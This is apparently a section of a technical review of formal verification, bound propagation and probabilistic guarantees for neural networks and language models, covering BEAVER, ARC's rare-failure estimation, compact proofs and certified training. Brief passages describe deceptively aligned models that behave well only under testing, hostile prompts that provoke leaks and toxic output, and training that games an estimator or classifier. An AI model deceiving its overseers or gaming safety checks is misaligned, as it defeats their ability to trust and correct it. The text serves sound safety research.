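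*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a model gives an acceptable response. Its program starts with an empty response and repeatedly picks the most probable unresolved response. If that response is unfinished, the program runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. If it is finished, a checking program classifies it as acceptable or not. At any point, the probability of an acceptable response is at least the total probability of the responses found acceptable, and at most 1 minus the total probability of those found unacceptable.

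Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers a request to list files by writing a command. The checker rejects any response that contains "rm", which deletes files, or one of two other risky terms. In the first run, the model gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15 and "rm" 0.12. After eight runs, BEAVER has found three acceptable commands with a total probability of 0.58 and one deletion command with 0.09. The chance of an acceptable response therefore lies between 0.58 and 0.91. The remaining 0.33 belongs to responses that each have a probability below 0.08, the tolerance at which this search stops.

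BEAVER's search order resolves every response above the tolerance in the fewest runs possible for a program that explores the tree one run at a time.

The BEAVER evaluation checked whether five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters would leak email addresses, write insecure code or produce toxic text. Each test had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary test requests with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counted as risky if the chance of an acceptable response was below 90 percent. For the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER proved that 155 of the code prompts were risky and 25 were safe, and left 120 undecided. On toxicity, it found 279 risky prompts and one safe one.

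Across the five models, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget in the toxicity test, but only 1.2 times as many in the insecure code test. A prompt took about two minutes, and the code and toxicity tests allowed up to 2,500 runs per prompt. For the model in the earlier estimate, 2,500 runs on a 1,000-token prompt would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, around 1/200,000 of the 10²³ needed for one round of CROWN.

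Response length limits BEAVER much more than model size does. The code and toxicity tests stopped at 32 tokens and the email test at 16. If the most likely token has a probability of 90 percent at every step, even the most likely response falls below 0.001 after 66 tokens. That was the tolerance in the longer tests, and below it BEAVER can't resolve anything further. At 1,000 tokens, the most likely response has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. BEAVER could still catch harm that appears in the first few words, but it could not show that a long answer is probably safe.

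Proving that harm is very rare is also difficult for short answers. To save memory, BEAVER drops the least likely tokens at each step and counts their probability as unresolved. In the tests, the dropped probability could be 1 percent or more per step, which is acceptable for a threshold of 90 percent but far too much for a limit of one in a million.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses model checking, an established technique for exploring all the states a system can reach. Its tool, LLMCHECKER, keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a chosen number or total probability, and groups the rest into a single end state. A standard model checker then computes the exact probability of, for example, biased wording. The paper applies LLMCHECKER to models including Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

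The result is exact only for the part of the tree that LLMCHECKER keeps. If each step drops 10 percent of the remaining probability, about 65 percent has been dropped after ten tokens. LLMCHECKER could then report a zero probability of biased wording even if most of the model's responses were biased. BEAVER avoids this problem by including the dropped probability in its upper limit.

### Sound bounds on the probability of a safe output

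Some methods combine an input distribution with the bound propagation used in ordinary verification. For example, suppose the input x of the small network from earlier is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the property is now that the output y is greater than −0.5. The property fails only when x is 0.9 or more, so it holds with a probability of 95 percent.

CROWN's lower bound for y was x − 2, which is never above −1, so without a split it proves nothing about this property. Splitting on the second unit gives two cases. When the unit is off, x is below ½ and y is at least 0, so the property holds. This case has a probability of 75 percent. When the unit is on, y is at least 4 − 5x, which exceeds −0.5 for x between 0.5 and 0.9. That interval has a probability of 20 percent, so the proved total is exactly 95 percent.

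*BaB-prob* (2025) automates this procedure for inputs with Gaussian noise. Wang and Tsiotras prove the method sound and complete for ReLU networks. In practice, their program estimates each case's probability by sampling, which leaves a small chance of error, usually below 1 in 10,000.

The program had 120 seconds to decide whether each network would give a safe output at least 95 percent of the time. The largest network classifies small photographs and, judging by its published dimensions, has about 12.6 million weights in fully connected layers. The program decided every case for this network, taking seven seconds on average. It decided only 57 percent of cases for a digit classifier with the same hidden layers, and 33 percent for a photograph classifier with four convolutional layers.

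*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that instead splits the input space into boxes. The program uses CROWN to find boxes that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and adds up their probabilities. It uses sampled points to place the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. For one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it proved in 47 seconds that the chance of a safe output is between 98.5 and 100 percent.

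Even this result can't rule out a failure rate of 1.5 percent. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs instead of five, the gap between the upper and lower limits ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points, although the program also stopped splitting sooner. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow extremely fast as inputs are added. This approach is therefore even further from working on language models than ordinary bound propagation is.

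### Attackers and changing use

The main objection to probabilistic guarantees is that they apply only to the distribution of inputs used in testing, while attackers choose their inputs and ordinary use changes over time. The methods differ in how far their guarantees extend to inputs an attacker chooses.

| Method | What is random | Does it hold if an attacker chooses the input? | Largest model tested |
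|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction (Hashemi and colleagues) | Input | No | 65.9 million parameters |
| Randomised smoothing (Chen and colleagues) | Noise added to the input | Yes, within a few tokens of a certified prompt | GPT-4o (size not public) |
| BEAVER (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Model's choice of tokens | Only for prompts already checked | 70 billion parameters |
| BaB-prob (Wang and Tsiotras) | Input | No | About 12.6 million weights |
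| Probabilistic hulls (Li and colleagues) | Input | No | About 13,000 parameters |

Whether a test finds a failure can depend heavily on how its inputs are chosen. Suppose the cat classifier fails only when 30 particular colour values are all in the upper half of their permitted range. A random image within the limit has about one chance in a billion of meeting this condition, so a test with a million random images would almost certainly find no failures. An attack that follows the network's gradients could raise all 30 values at once.

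A few attackers can also push the failure rate across all users' queries above the established limit. If one query in a million comes from an attacker using a prompt that always makes the model fail, the failure rate is one in a million, a thousand times the limit that three billion runs without a failure had established.

One reply is to include attacks in the test. Wadhwa and colleagues paired each request with 100 to 200 hostile sets of instructions, then used the Clopper–Pearson interval to extend the results from 300 prompts to the whole collection. With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the prompts in the email collection were risky for every model. This is strong evidence that the models are unsafe, but a good result would be weaker evidence of safety, because an attacker can write instructions that aren't in the collection. A developer could avoid statistics over prompts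 by checking every prompt on a fixed list, but no list could include every possible prompt.

Attackers can also send the same prompt repeatedly. A prompt that BEAVER certifies as safe at the 90 percent threshold may still produce a harmful answer one time in ten. At that rate, someone who sends it 22 times would have a 90 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Monitoring works better against gradual changes in ordinary use than against attackers. If no input becomes more than r times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of r. For example, if r is 100, a failure rate of at most one in a billion would rise to at most one in ten million. Attackers break this condition by sending an input that almost never occurred in the test. If only one user in a million is an attacker, overall usage statistics will hardly change.

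Developers can also repeat the test on recent queries. Each new test is another chance for a misleading pass, so keeping 95 percent confidence across 12 monthly tests raises the limit for each clean test from 3/n to about 5.5/n. Developers can offset this by using fewer than twice as many samples per test. Repeated tests work well for failures that a developer can find and fix, but they help much less when a single failure would be irreversible.

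### Estimating rare failures from a network's internals

A much smaller failure probability in testing would allow for larger differences between testing and use. If it were below 10⁻¹⁵, the failure rate in use would stay below one in a billion even if those differences made failures a million times more likely. Establishing that bound by sampling would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ runs without a failure, or roughly 33,000 times the computation of the training run in the earlier estimate.

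The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, is trying to estimate such probabilities from a network's weights instead. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives deceptive alignment as one reason. A deceptively aligned model would behave well during training and testing while pursuing other goals, so the inputs that trigger its bad behaviour might never appear in a test.

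Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two kinds of method for estimating these probabilities on small transformers with a precisely defined distribution of inputs. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for the bias in that search. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal scores and extends it to values too rare to observe. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best, though it depends on finding examples of the failure.

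*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), ARC's latest result, describes a method called cumulant propagation, which estimates a network's average output without running the network. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, summary statistics such as the mean and variance of the network's values.

A single ReLU shows why this can be faster. If its input follows a standard bell curve, a formula immediately gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 340,000 runs to bring the typical error down to 0.001. In a wide network with random weights, each unit adds up many small contributions, so the sum roughly follows a bell curve and similar formulas apply at the next layer. This method therefore works better in wider networks, where interval bounds are looser.

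On random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greater for rarer outputs, which matter most for safety. The paper proves that, for any fixed depth, the method beats sampling once the network is wide enough.

These networks are untrained, and tiny compared with a language model. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. Training makes a network's weights depend on one another, so the bell-curve approximation may no longer hold. ARC's broader hope rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Hilton's talk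 *Low probability estimation* explains it as the idea that an algorithm that uses a network's structure should be able to estimate anything that sampling can, at least as well.

Even if this works for trained networks, it will produce an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound. The accuracy results describe typical errors over many random networks, so the error for any one network could be much larger. The method also needs a distribution of inputs and a formal definition of failure.

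These weaknesses matter because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use the estimates in training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Such training would reward any change that lowers the estimate, even if the change only makes the estimate wrong. The plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate during this training, and nobody has built one for a trained language model. Even for random networks, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that current methods break down as depth grows, and invites outside researchers to find better ones.

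## Could shorter proofs or easier networks close the gap?

The Alignment Research Center's estimates lack the certainty of a proof. The centre has also funded research that tries to keep that certainty and shorten the proof, by using an explanation of how a network works to skip most of the computation. Certified training changes the network instead of the proof method, so that simple bounds become tight enough. Neither approach is close to frontier scale. The largest language model on which researchers have tried an explanation-based proof appears to have 33 million parameters, and the bound for the whole model was too loose to be useful. Certified training works on small image classifiers but makes them less accurate.

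### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers to find the largest number in a list. In the main version of the task, each list has four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible lists. Each model has one attention head, no ReLU layer and about 8,300 parameters. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and the models answered an average of 99.92 percent of all lists correctly.

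The goal was to prove a lower limit on that accuracy. Each proof combines a program that computes a number from a model's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. The argument only has to be written once, so the length of the proof for a particular model is roughly the number of operations the program performs. The simplest program runs the model on every list, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion.

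The shorter proofs rely on how the models work. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number comes last in the list.

Because attention takes a weighted average, a proof can cover complicated lists by checking simpler ones. For example, the model must be right on the list 12, 50, 31, 7 if it is right on all lists ending in 7 that contain only 50, 7 and 12, and on all lists ending in 7 that contain only 50, 7 and 31. The program therefore needs to check only lists with at most three distinct numbers. An even shorter proof groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them. The shortest also avoids multiplying out the matrices that produce the attention scores.

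| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also lump small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also avoid multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The last two proofs take a similar number of operations here, but part of the last one grows more slowly as models get wider.

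The savings are much greater for longer lists. With 20 numbers, running the network on every list would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. Checking lists with at most three distinct numbers took less than two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4 percent. An explanation can therefore avoid the exponential growth in the number of inputs that makes it impossible to test a language model on every prompt.

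These bounds don't rely on sampling, so an unlucky sample can't make them wrong, but they still allow failures. For lists of four numbers, a bound of 95.3 percent leaves about 790,000 lists without a guarantee, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. An attacker could choose any of the lists a model gets wrong, and the proof doesn't identify them.

### How small errors add up

The explanation is only approximately true, so the proof has to allow for whatever the explanation leaves out. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues separated the main pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, from a remainder that looked like random noise.

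In one model, the noise changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, neighbouring numbers typically differ by about 7, so the noise has little effect on which number gets the most attention. But finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out all four matrices, which is the work that a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. Methods that examine the matrices separately give much looser bounds:

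| How the proof bounds the noise | Bound |
|---|---|
| Exact value | 1.85 |
| Multiply all four matrices, then bound how far the result can stretch an input | 10.7 |
| Bound the stretch of each matrix separately | 43 |
| Bound the differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Combine the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

With a bound of 97, the noise could outweigh a gap of 13 between two numbers in the list. A bound of 2,732 is several times larger than the score difference between 0 and 63, so it proves nothing about which number gets the most attention. The choice of bound also greatly affects the accuracy that can be proved for this model. A careful method that multiplies some of the matrices together proved 63.5 percent, while bounding the row differences one matrix at a time proved only 29.3 percent.

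Interval bounds fail for the same reason. If it isn't known how errors combine, a proof has to cover the case where they all add up in the worst way. Here the problem arises with four matrices in a single head. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable explanation for why noise doesn't build up across a network's layers. They suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, an approach the Alignment Research Center is now pursuing.

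### From toy tasks to a small language model

The models that find the largest number lack the ReLU layers that contain most of a normal transformer's parameters. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one such layer, with 512 ReLU units, in a transformer that adds numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the layer and what comes out, but had confirmed this only by trying every input.

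Yip and colleagues found that each unit computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. The rectangles' total area approximates an integral equal to ⅔cos(k(a + b − c)), where a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer and k is a constant. The integral is largest when c is the correct answer. A standard argument limits the error from replacing an integral with rectangles, so Yip and colleagues could bound the layer's error on all inputs in time proportional to its number of parameters. Such a proof can't be much shorter, because a program normally has to read every parameter at least once.

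Even a good explanation of how networks perform a task may not fit every network that learns the task. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 pairs to test. Their proof builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. The idealised network is symmetric, so a single run is enough to check it on every pair. The rest of the proof bounds how far the real network can differ from the idealised one.

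This took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair. It proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks, but it proved nothing for about half, even though those networks were also accurate. Wu and colleagues found that in many of the failures, the weights actually departed from the explanation. An earlier explanation from other researchers gave a bound of zero for every network.

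The failures are useful for interpretability research because they expose gaps in an explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods and consider compact proofs promising because they take account of many qualities of a good explanation. This assessment isn't independent, since Jaburi also worked on the rearrangement networks. It also concerns how to judge explanations rather than how to verify large models.

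In all of these studies, researchers had to devise a proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's internal numbers, at many layers, as combinations of a few features. The same recipe turns any crosscoder into a proof about its model. If εₗ is the error of the description at layer l, then

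εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + tₗ,

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can stretch a change and tₗ is the new error that arises at that layer. The stretching factors multiply. If each layer could double an error, ten layers would make the first one about a thousand times as large.

The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 85,000 times as many parameters. The bound was useful within a single ReLU layer but vacuous for the whole model, where it ruled nothing out. Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same unit. A penalty during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30 to 60 percent with almost no loss in accuracy, and to 80 percent with about 20 percent more error. The penalty makes the crosscoder's description of the model easier to use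 in a proof but doesn't change the model itself.

### Training a network to be easy to verify

Two networks can give the same outputs and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. In the hand-worked example, interval bounds put y = 3h₁ − 4h₂ between −4 and 3, which was too loose to prove that y > −1.5. Adding one more unit solves the problem:

y = ReLU(3h₁ − 4h₂ + 1) − 1

For every x between −1 and 1, the sum inside the new ReLU is at least zero, so the ReLU leaves the output unchanged. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so interval bounds now prove that y ≥ −1.

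Someone who knows the true minimum can add this unit by hand, but certified training has to find suitable weights automatically. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to increase the margin m(x) on each example. Certified training instead computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over a set X around the example, and adjusts the weights to increase that bound. The bound is a function of the weights, so the usual gradient methods work.

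Large weights widen interval bounds, so this training favours smaller ones. It also favours units that stay either on or off throughout X. The bounds can be too wide to guide training at first, so developers usually start with a very small X and gradually enlarge it. Other kinds of bound can also work. Kaulen and colleagues report that the verifier CORA can train robust networks by passing zonotopes, which are more flexible shapes than boxes, through a network in batches on a GPU.

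Certified training can nearly close the gap between what is true and what a fast verifier can prove. Salman and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained this way, and the best convex bound came within three percentage points of the exact figure.

Colour photographs are harder. The 2026 contest's classifiers trained for changes of 2/255 label about 84 percent of the images correctly, with at most 66 percent proved robust. Those trained for changes four times as large label only about 57 percent correctly. Networks trained only for accuracy label well over 95 percent of such photographs correctly, so training for the smaller changes lowers accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and training for the larger ones lowers it by nearly 40.

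Part of this loss may be unavoidable, because a robust classifier can't use faint details that a permitted change could erase. The rest comes from loose bounds. Certified training penalises a network for these even if the network is robust, so it rules out some weights that would have worked well.

### Certified training and language models

It's unclear whether a language model trained with interval bounds would still be capable, and this is a bigger obstacle than the extra computation. Interval bounds take about as much computation as running a network twice, so training with them might take two or three times as much as normal training. A frontier developer could provide that for an important model.

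Researchers have used interval bounds to train small text classifiers to withstand synonym swaps. The closest attempt with a model that generates text is probably Newhouse and colleagues' 145-million-parameter transformer. They limited how much each part of the network could amplify changes to its input, instead of training with bounds for chosen inputs. The version with a useful bound was slightly more than half as accurate as an ordinary model.

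In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied certified training to networks that interpretability researchers use as readable stand-ins for parts of a language model. One example is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's internal numbers as a short list of active features. They wanted to prove that a stand-in stays close to the original when someone replaces the words of a sentence with synonyms. For layer 6 of GPT-2, training the stand-in with set-based bounds cut the largest provable difference by about 90 percent. It also shortened the feature lists to an average of about 14 active features.

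This training left GPT-2 unchanged. Verifiers couldn't bound the earlier layers tightly enough, so verification started from a set built around sampled values at layer 6, and the proofs don't cover the whole path from sentence to feature. Ladner and Althoff also tried to prove that the 20 most active features would stay in place, but succeeded for only two or three. They attribute this mostly to GPT-2, which changed its predicted next token after 21 percent of single-word synonym swaps.

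One proposal would extend the proofs to a complete model. Each block of the model gets its own box of permitted inputs, and a verifier proves that every output of one block falls inside the next block's box. If all the boxes fit together, the proof covers the whole model without one long calculation in which the bounds widen through 100 layers. Where the outputs don't fit, a developer can enlarge the next box, spend more time computing tighter bounds, or retrain the block. The boxes don't fit yet, because at layer 6 the set of permitted inputs used for the GPT-2 stand-in was about five times too small. Retraining could help, but each block would have to handle everything the previous one might produce, and the same kind of restriction lowers the accuracy of image classifiers.

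### What AI proof search changes

AI systems now write long mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to produce machine-checked versions of their own theorems. The check doesn't depend on who wrote a proof or how they found it, so people can use AI to search for proofs without trusting its reasoning.

AI could remove much of the human labour from compact proofs. Gross and colleagues designed 102 proof strategies for a single task. An AI could try many more and look for explanations of the network that people have missed. It could also improve ordinary verifiers by inventing new cutting planes or choosing better units to split. In β-CROWN's tests, a better splitting rule alone more than halved the average number of cases.

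But success in mathematics doesn't show that short proofs about networks exist. A theorem usually has a short statement, and mathematicians tend to choose problems where they expect the answer to have a reason. A property of a trained network depends on billions or trillions of particular weights, and it may hold only because a huge number of small effects happen to cancel out. In that case, better search won't help, because the shortest proof may be little shorter than checking the cases one by one.

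Complexity theory makes part of this concern precise. A proof is short here if its length is at most a fixed polynomial, such as the square or the cube, in the size of the network and the property, and a program can check it in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one.

Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property is NP-complete, and the counterexample is a short proof of a "yes". Deciding whether the property holds for every input is therefore coNP-complete, so any problem in coNP can be converted into it efficiently. If every true property of a ReLU network had a short proof, so would every "yes" to a problem in coNP, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it.

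Unless NP equals coNP, some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof. This applies to every proof system whose proofs a computer can check efficiently, and even the most intelligent search cannot overcome this limit.

However, the argument applies to an infinite family of ever larger networks and doesn't show that any particular network is hard. The hard cases could all be artificial, so the argument doesn't show whether trained networks are hard.

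A proof that is short in this technical sense could also be far too long in practice. If its length grew with the square of the number of parameters, a proof about Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 8 × 10²⁴ steps, less than half the number of operations estimated earlier for a training run. If its length grew with the cube, it would take 2 × 10³⁷ steps, about a trillion times the number of operations in the training run.

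The evidence from trained networks is limited and mixed. The models that find the largest of 20 numbers have proofs vastly shorter than a check of every list, so training can produce networks with short proofs. For half of the rearrangement networks, the same method proved nothing. A better explanation of those networks might give a short proof, and an AI could search for that explanation. But if the AI failed to find one, it would remain unclear whether one exists.

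A developer also has some choice about which network to verify. Training a new rearrangement network from a different random start would give a provable one nearly half the time. One group of the unprovable networks also had larger weights and fitted the task less well, so selecting for provability there would probably have improved quality too. In Newhouse and colleagues' language model, however, a tight bound reduced quality.

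## What would a frontier model be proved to do?

Even if a verifier could prove or disprove any property of a frontier model overnight, someone would still have to define the property formally. Today's formal languages can express narrow properties, such as a valid output format, but nobody has a formal definition of dangerous help or deception. Several useful properties are harder to define than an output format but easier than deception, and most of them concern particular data or particular actions.

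### What the specification language can express

The verifiers in VNN-COMP take specifications written in a language called VNN-LIB. A version 1.0 query lists conditions on the network's inputs (X0, X1 and so on) and outputs (Y0, Y1 and so on) that together describe a counterexample. Most of the conditions are linear inequalities, though the grammar also allows multiplication.

For the cat photograph, 6,144 inequalities, two for each colour value, set the permitted range. One more condition is that at least one of the other nine scores equals or exceeds the score for "cat".

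*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists the weaknesses of version 1.0. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so different verifiers read incompatible variants. A query could cover only one network, with one input and one output, and users couldn't specify which kind of numbers the verifier should assume.

Version 2.0, which Daggitt announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025), addresses all of these. A query can now refer to several networks, to several copies of the same network, and to values in hidden layers. With two copies, a developer can express monotonicity by requiring that if the first copy gets the larger input, it gives the larger output. With two networks that share a layout but have different weights, a developer can ask whether a compressed model still gives the same answers as the original. The query must also name a number type. If that type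 is "real", the verifier is allowed to ignore rounding, so the proof may not hold for the running system.

This language can easily express "every prompt". A language model receives each token as a whole number, between 0 and about 50,000 for GPT-2. Two inequalities set that range for each token, so 2,000 inequalities describe every prompt of 1,000 tokens.

The condition on the output is the hard part to write. One run of a language model only scores the possible next tokens, so a query about a 100-token reply would need 100 linked copies of the model. Even then, the query could refer only to token numbers, because VNN-LIB cannot express what a sentence means.

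### From output formats to honesty

The table ranks six candidate properties by how fully someone could write them in a formal language, starting with the easiest.

| Property | Formal version | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to small changes | A box of numbers or a list of substitutions | Rewordings outside the set |
| Valid output format | A grammar | Whether the content is true or safe |
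| Never emitting a listed string | The list | Other ways to write the same thing |
| Never leaking given data | The reply must not depend on the data | Legitimate uses of the data |
| Refusing dangerous help | Only a stand-in, such as a classifier | Cases the stand-in gets wrong |
| Not deceiving | None that researchers agree on | What the model believes and intends |

Verifiers already prove robustness for small networks. Output formats can be defined as precisely as robustness. The grammar of JSON, a common format for exchanging data, fits on one page, and a short program can check any reply against it. That check would not detect an incorrect medical dose in a valid JSON file.

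Proving that a model never writes a particular string requires only one copy of the model in the query. Suppose the string consists of three tokens. If the third token is never the model's top choice when the context ends with the first two, a model that always picks its top choice can't write the string. This condition is stricter than necessary, because it also covers contexts where the user typed the first two tokens. It also isn't quite enough, because the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways, and the query has to cover them all.

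The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples its tokens at random could produce any string, and the developer can't prove that it will never produce a particular one. The developer would have to prove instead that the probability of a forbidden string is below some limit, such as one in a billion, or filter the output with an ordinary program.

Leaks are harder to define, because a model can reveal a secret without copying it, by paraphrasing it, translating it, or answering a series of yes-or-no questions about it. Non-interference, a definition from computer security, covers all of these cases by requiring the output to be the same whatever the secret is.

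A bank's assistant might have Alice's balance in its prompt while it answers Bob. A query could require two copies of the model, given inputs that differ only in that balance, to produce the same next token. If this holds in every context, including every partly written reply, the two copies will write identical replies and Bob can learn nothing about the balance.

That condition is too strict when Alice herself asks. If she wants to know whether she can afford something that costs £500, the answer has to depend on her balance. The developer could weaken the condition to require the same reply for two balances only when both are above £500 or both are below it. But someone has to write an exception like this for each legitimate use. Information the model learned in training is even harder to handle, because the natural comparison is with a model trained without it, which may not exist.

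Whether a system is being deceptive depends on what it believes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a rule against advice that an AI believes to be harmful. It points out that verifying this rule would require a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, and that a rule against lying has similar problems. VNN-LIB 2.0 can refer to hidden layers, so a developer could write a rule about a probe that is supposed to detect falsehoods. The proof would then be about the probe's reading, which may not match what the model believes. A model can also mislead people using only true statements.

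### An example: no instructions for making a weapon

Suppose the property is that, whatever the prompt, the reply gives no instructions for making a weapon.

The simplest formal version is a list of forbidden passages, but a thorough list would itself be a weapons manual, and reworded passages wouldn't match it. If a set of instructions has 20 steps and there are three ways to write each step, the whole text has about 3.5 billion versions. Translating it, encoding it or spreading it over several conversations would add more. Shorter entries on the list would catch more versions, but they would also block harmless text, since the names of explosives appear in chemistry textbooks and news reports.

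The developer could instead train a classifier g to score how dangerous a reply is, and prove that g(f(x)) stays below a threshold for every prompt x. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows both networks in one query. This would be a strong result, because no prompt could make the model write anything that g flags.

However, any dangerous reply the verified model could still give would be one that g misses. Even if g caught 99.9 percent of dangerous replies in a test, that wouldn't limit how many the model can produce, because the proof rules out only the replies that g catches. Retraining the model until the proof succeeds could make this worse, because it rewards dangerous replies that g misses as much as safe ones.

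Verifying g as well would help only in part. A verifier could prove that changing a few tokens never makes g stop flagging a reply. But proving that g is right about which replies are dangerous would require a definition of "dangerous", and g was trained because there wasn't one.

A third version would require that no reply raise anyone's chance of building a weapon by more than some small amount. This version comes closest to the real goal, because people care most about a reply's effect. But calculating that chance requires knowing who reads the reply, what they already know, which materials they can get and what they could have found elsewhere. The same paragraph might be harmless to nearly every reader and supply the missing step to one. This version therefore needs a mathematical model of the world.

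### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework for proving things about effects, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world around it
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right

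The guarantee can be a strict proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. The world model can also include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37 percent after 1,000 steps, so long-term guarantees need a very accurate model.

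The paper ranks ways of obtaining a specification from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a specification that encodes everything people might want in every context). At level 3, people write formal rules for limited properties, as with the list of forbidden passages. At level 4, the rule is a logical formula, but neural networks, such as the classifier g, define some of its concepts. At level 5, AI writes a specification in parts and people check every part. A hand-written rule about the effects of every reply would be at level 6.

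Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge difficulties at the higher levels. Their example of a hard case is a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. They also warn that a stand-in for harm may work well in normal situations but fail once an AI system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Learning the specification from people's choices doesn't avoid this difficulty, because most kinds of data, in any amount, are consistent with several sets of preferences.

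### Three objections

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars showed that the program was free of certain internal faults, but it didn't cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounted for about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so about 80 percent would remain even if the software were perfect.

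Dickson also doubts that anyone could build the necessary world models. To judge whether a chatbot's reply will spread misinformation, a world model would have to cover everywhere people might post the reply and everyone who might read it. Even the definition of misinformation is unclear, since a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The first objection, which this section sets aside, is that model weights are far too large for formal tools. The second is that even if formal tools could handle the weights, someone would still have to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program-testing tool, would rather people worked directly on which threats matter and why.

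*Specifications Don't Exist*, from the software verification company Galois, argues that most systems, such as web browsers, have no precise and coherent specification to discover. A compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, does have one, so verifying a large compiler is "merely expensive".

Galois learned this when it tried to write a formal specification of PDF. The format has an official standard and many programs that read it, but users blame the program when a faulty file won't open, so each program repairs faulty files in its own way. For most files in a large collection, nobody can say whether they are good or bad. After several years of work, Galois had a specification that matched neither what PDF readers do nor what they should do.

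A chatbot is harder to specify than PDF, because it has no official standard and its users want conflicting things. This is mainly a problem for complete specifications, and proving that a frontier model avoids one specific kind of failure doesn't require a full description of good behaviour. The article itself includes an example of a partial specification that works well. The compiler for the programming language Rust guarantees that programs written in the language's safe part have no memory errors, whatever else they do.

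### The dispute over DNA synthesis

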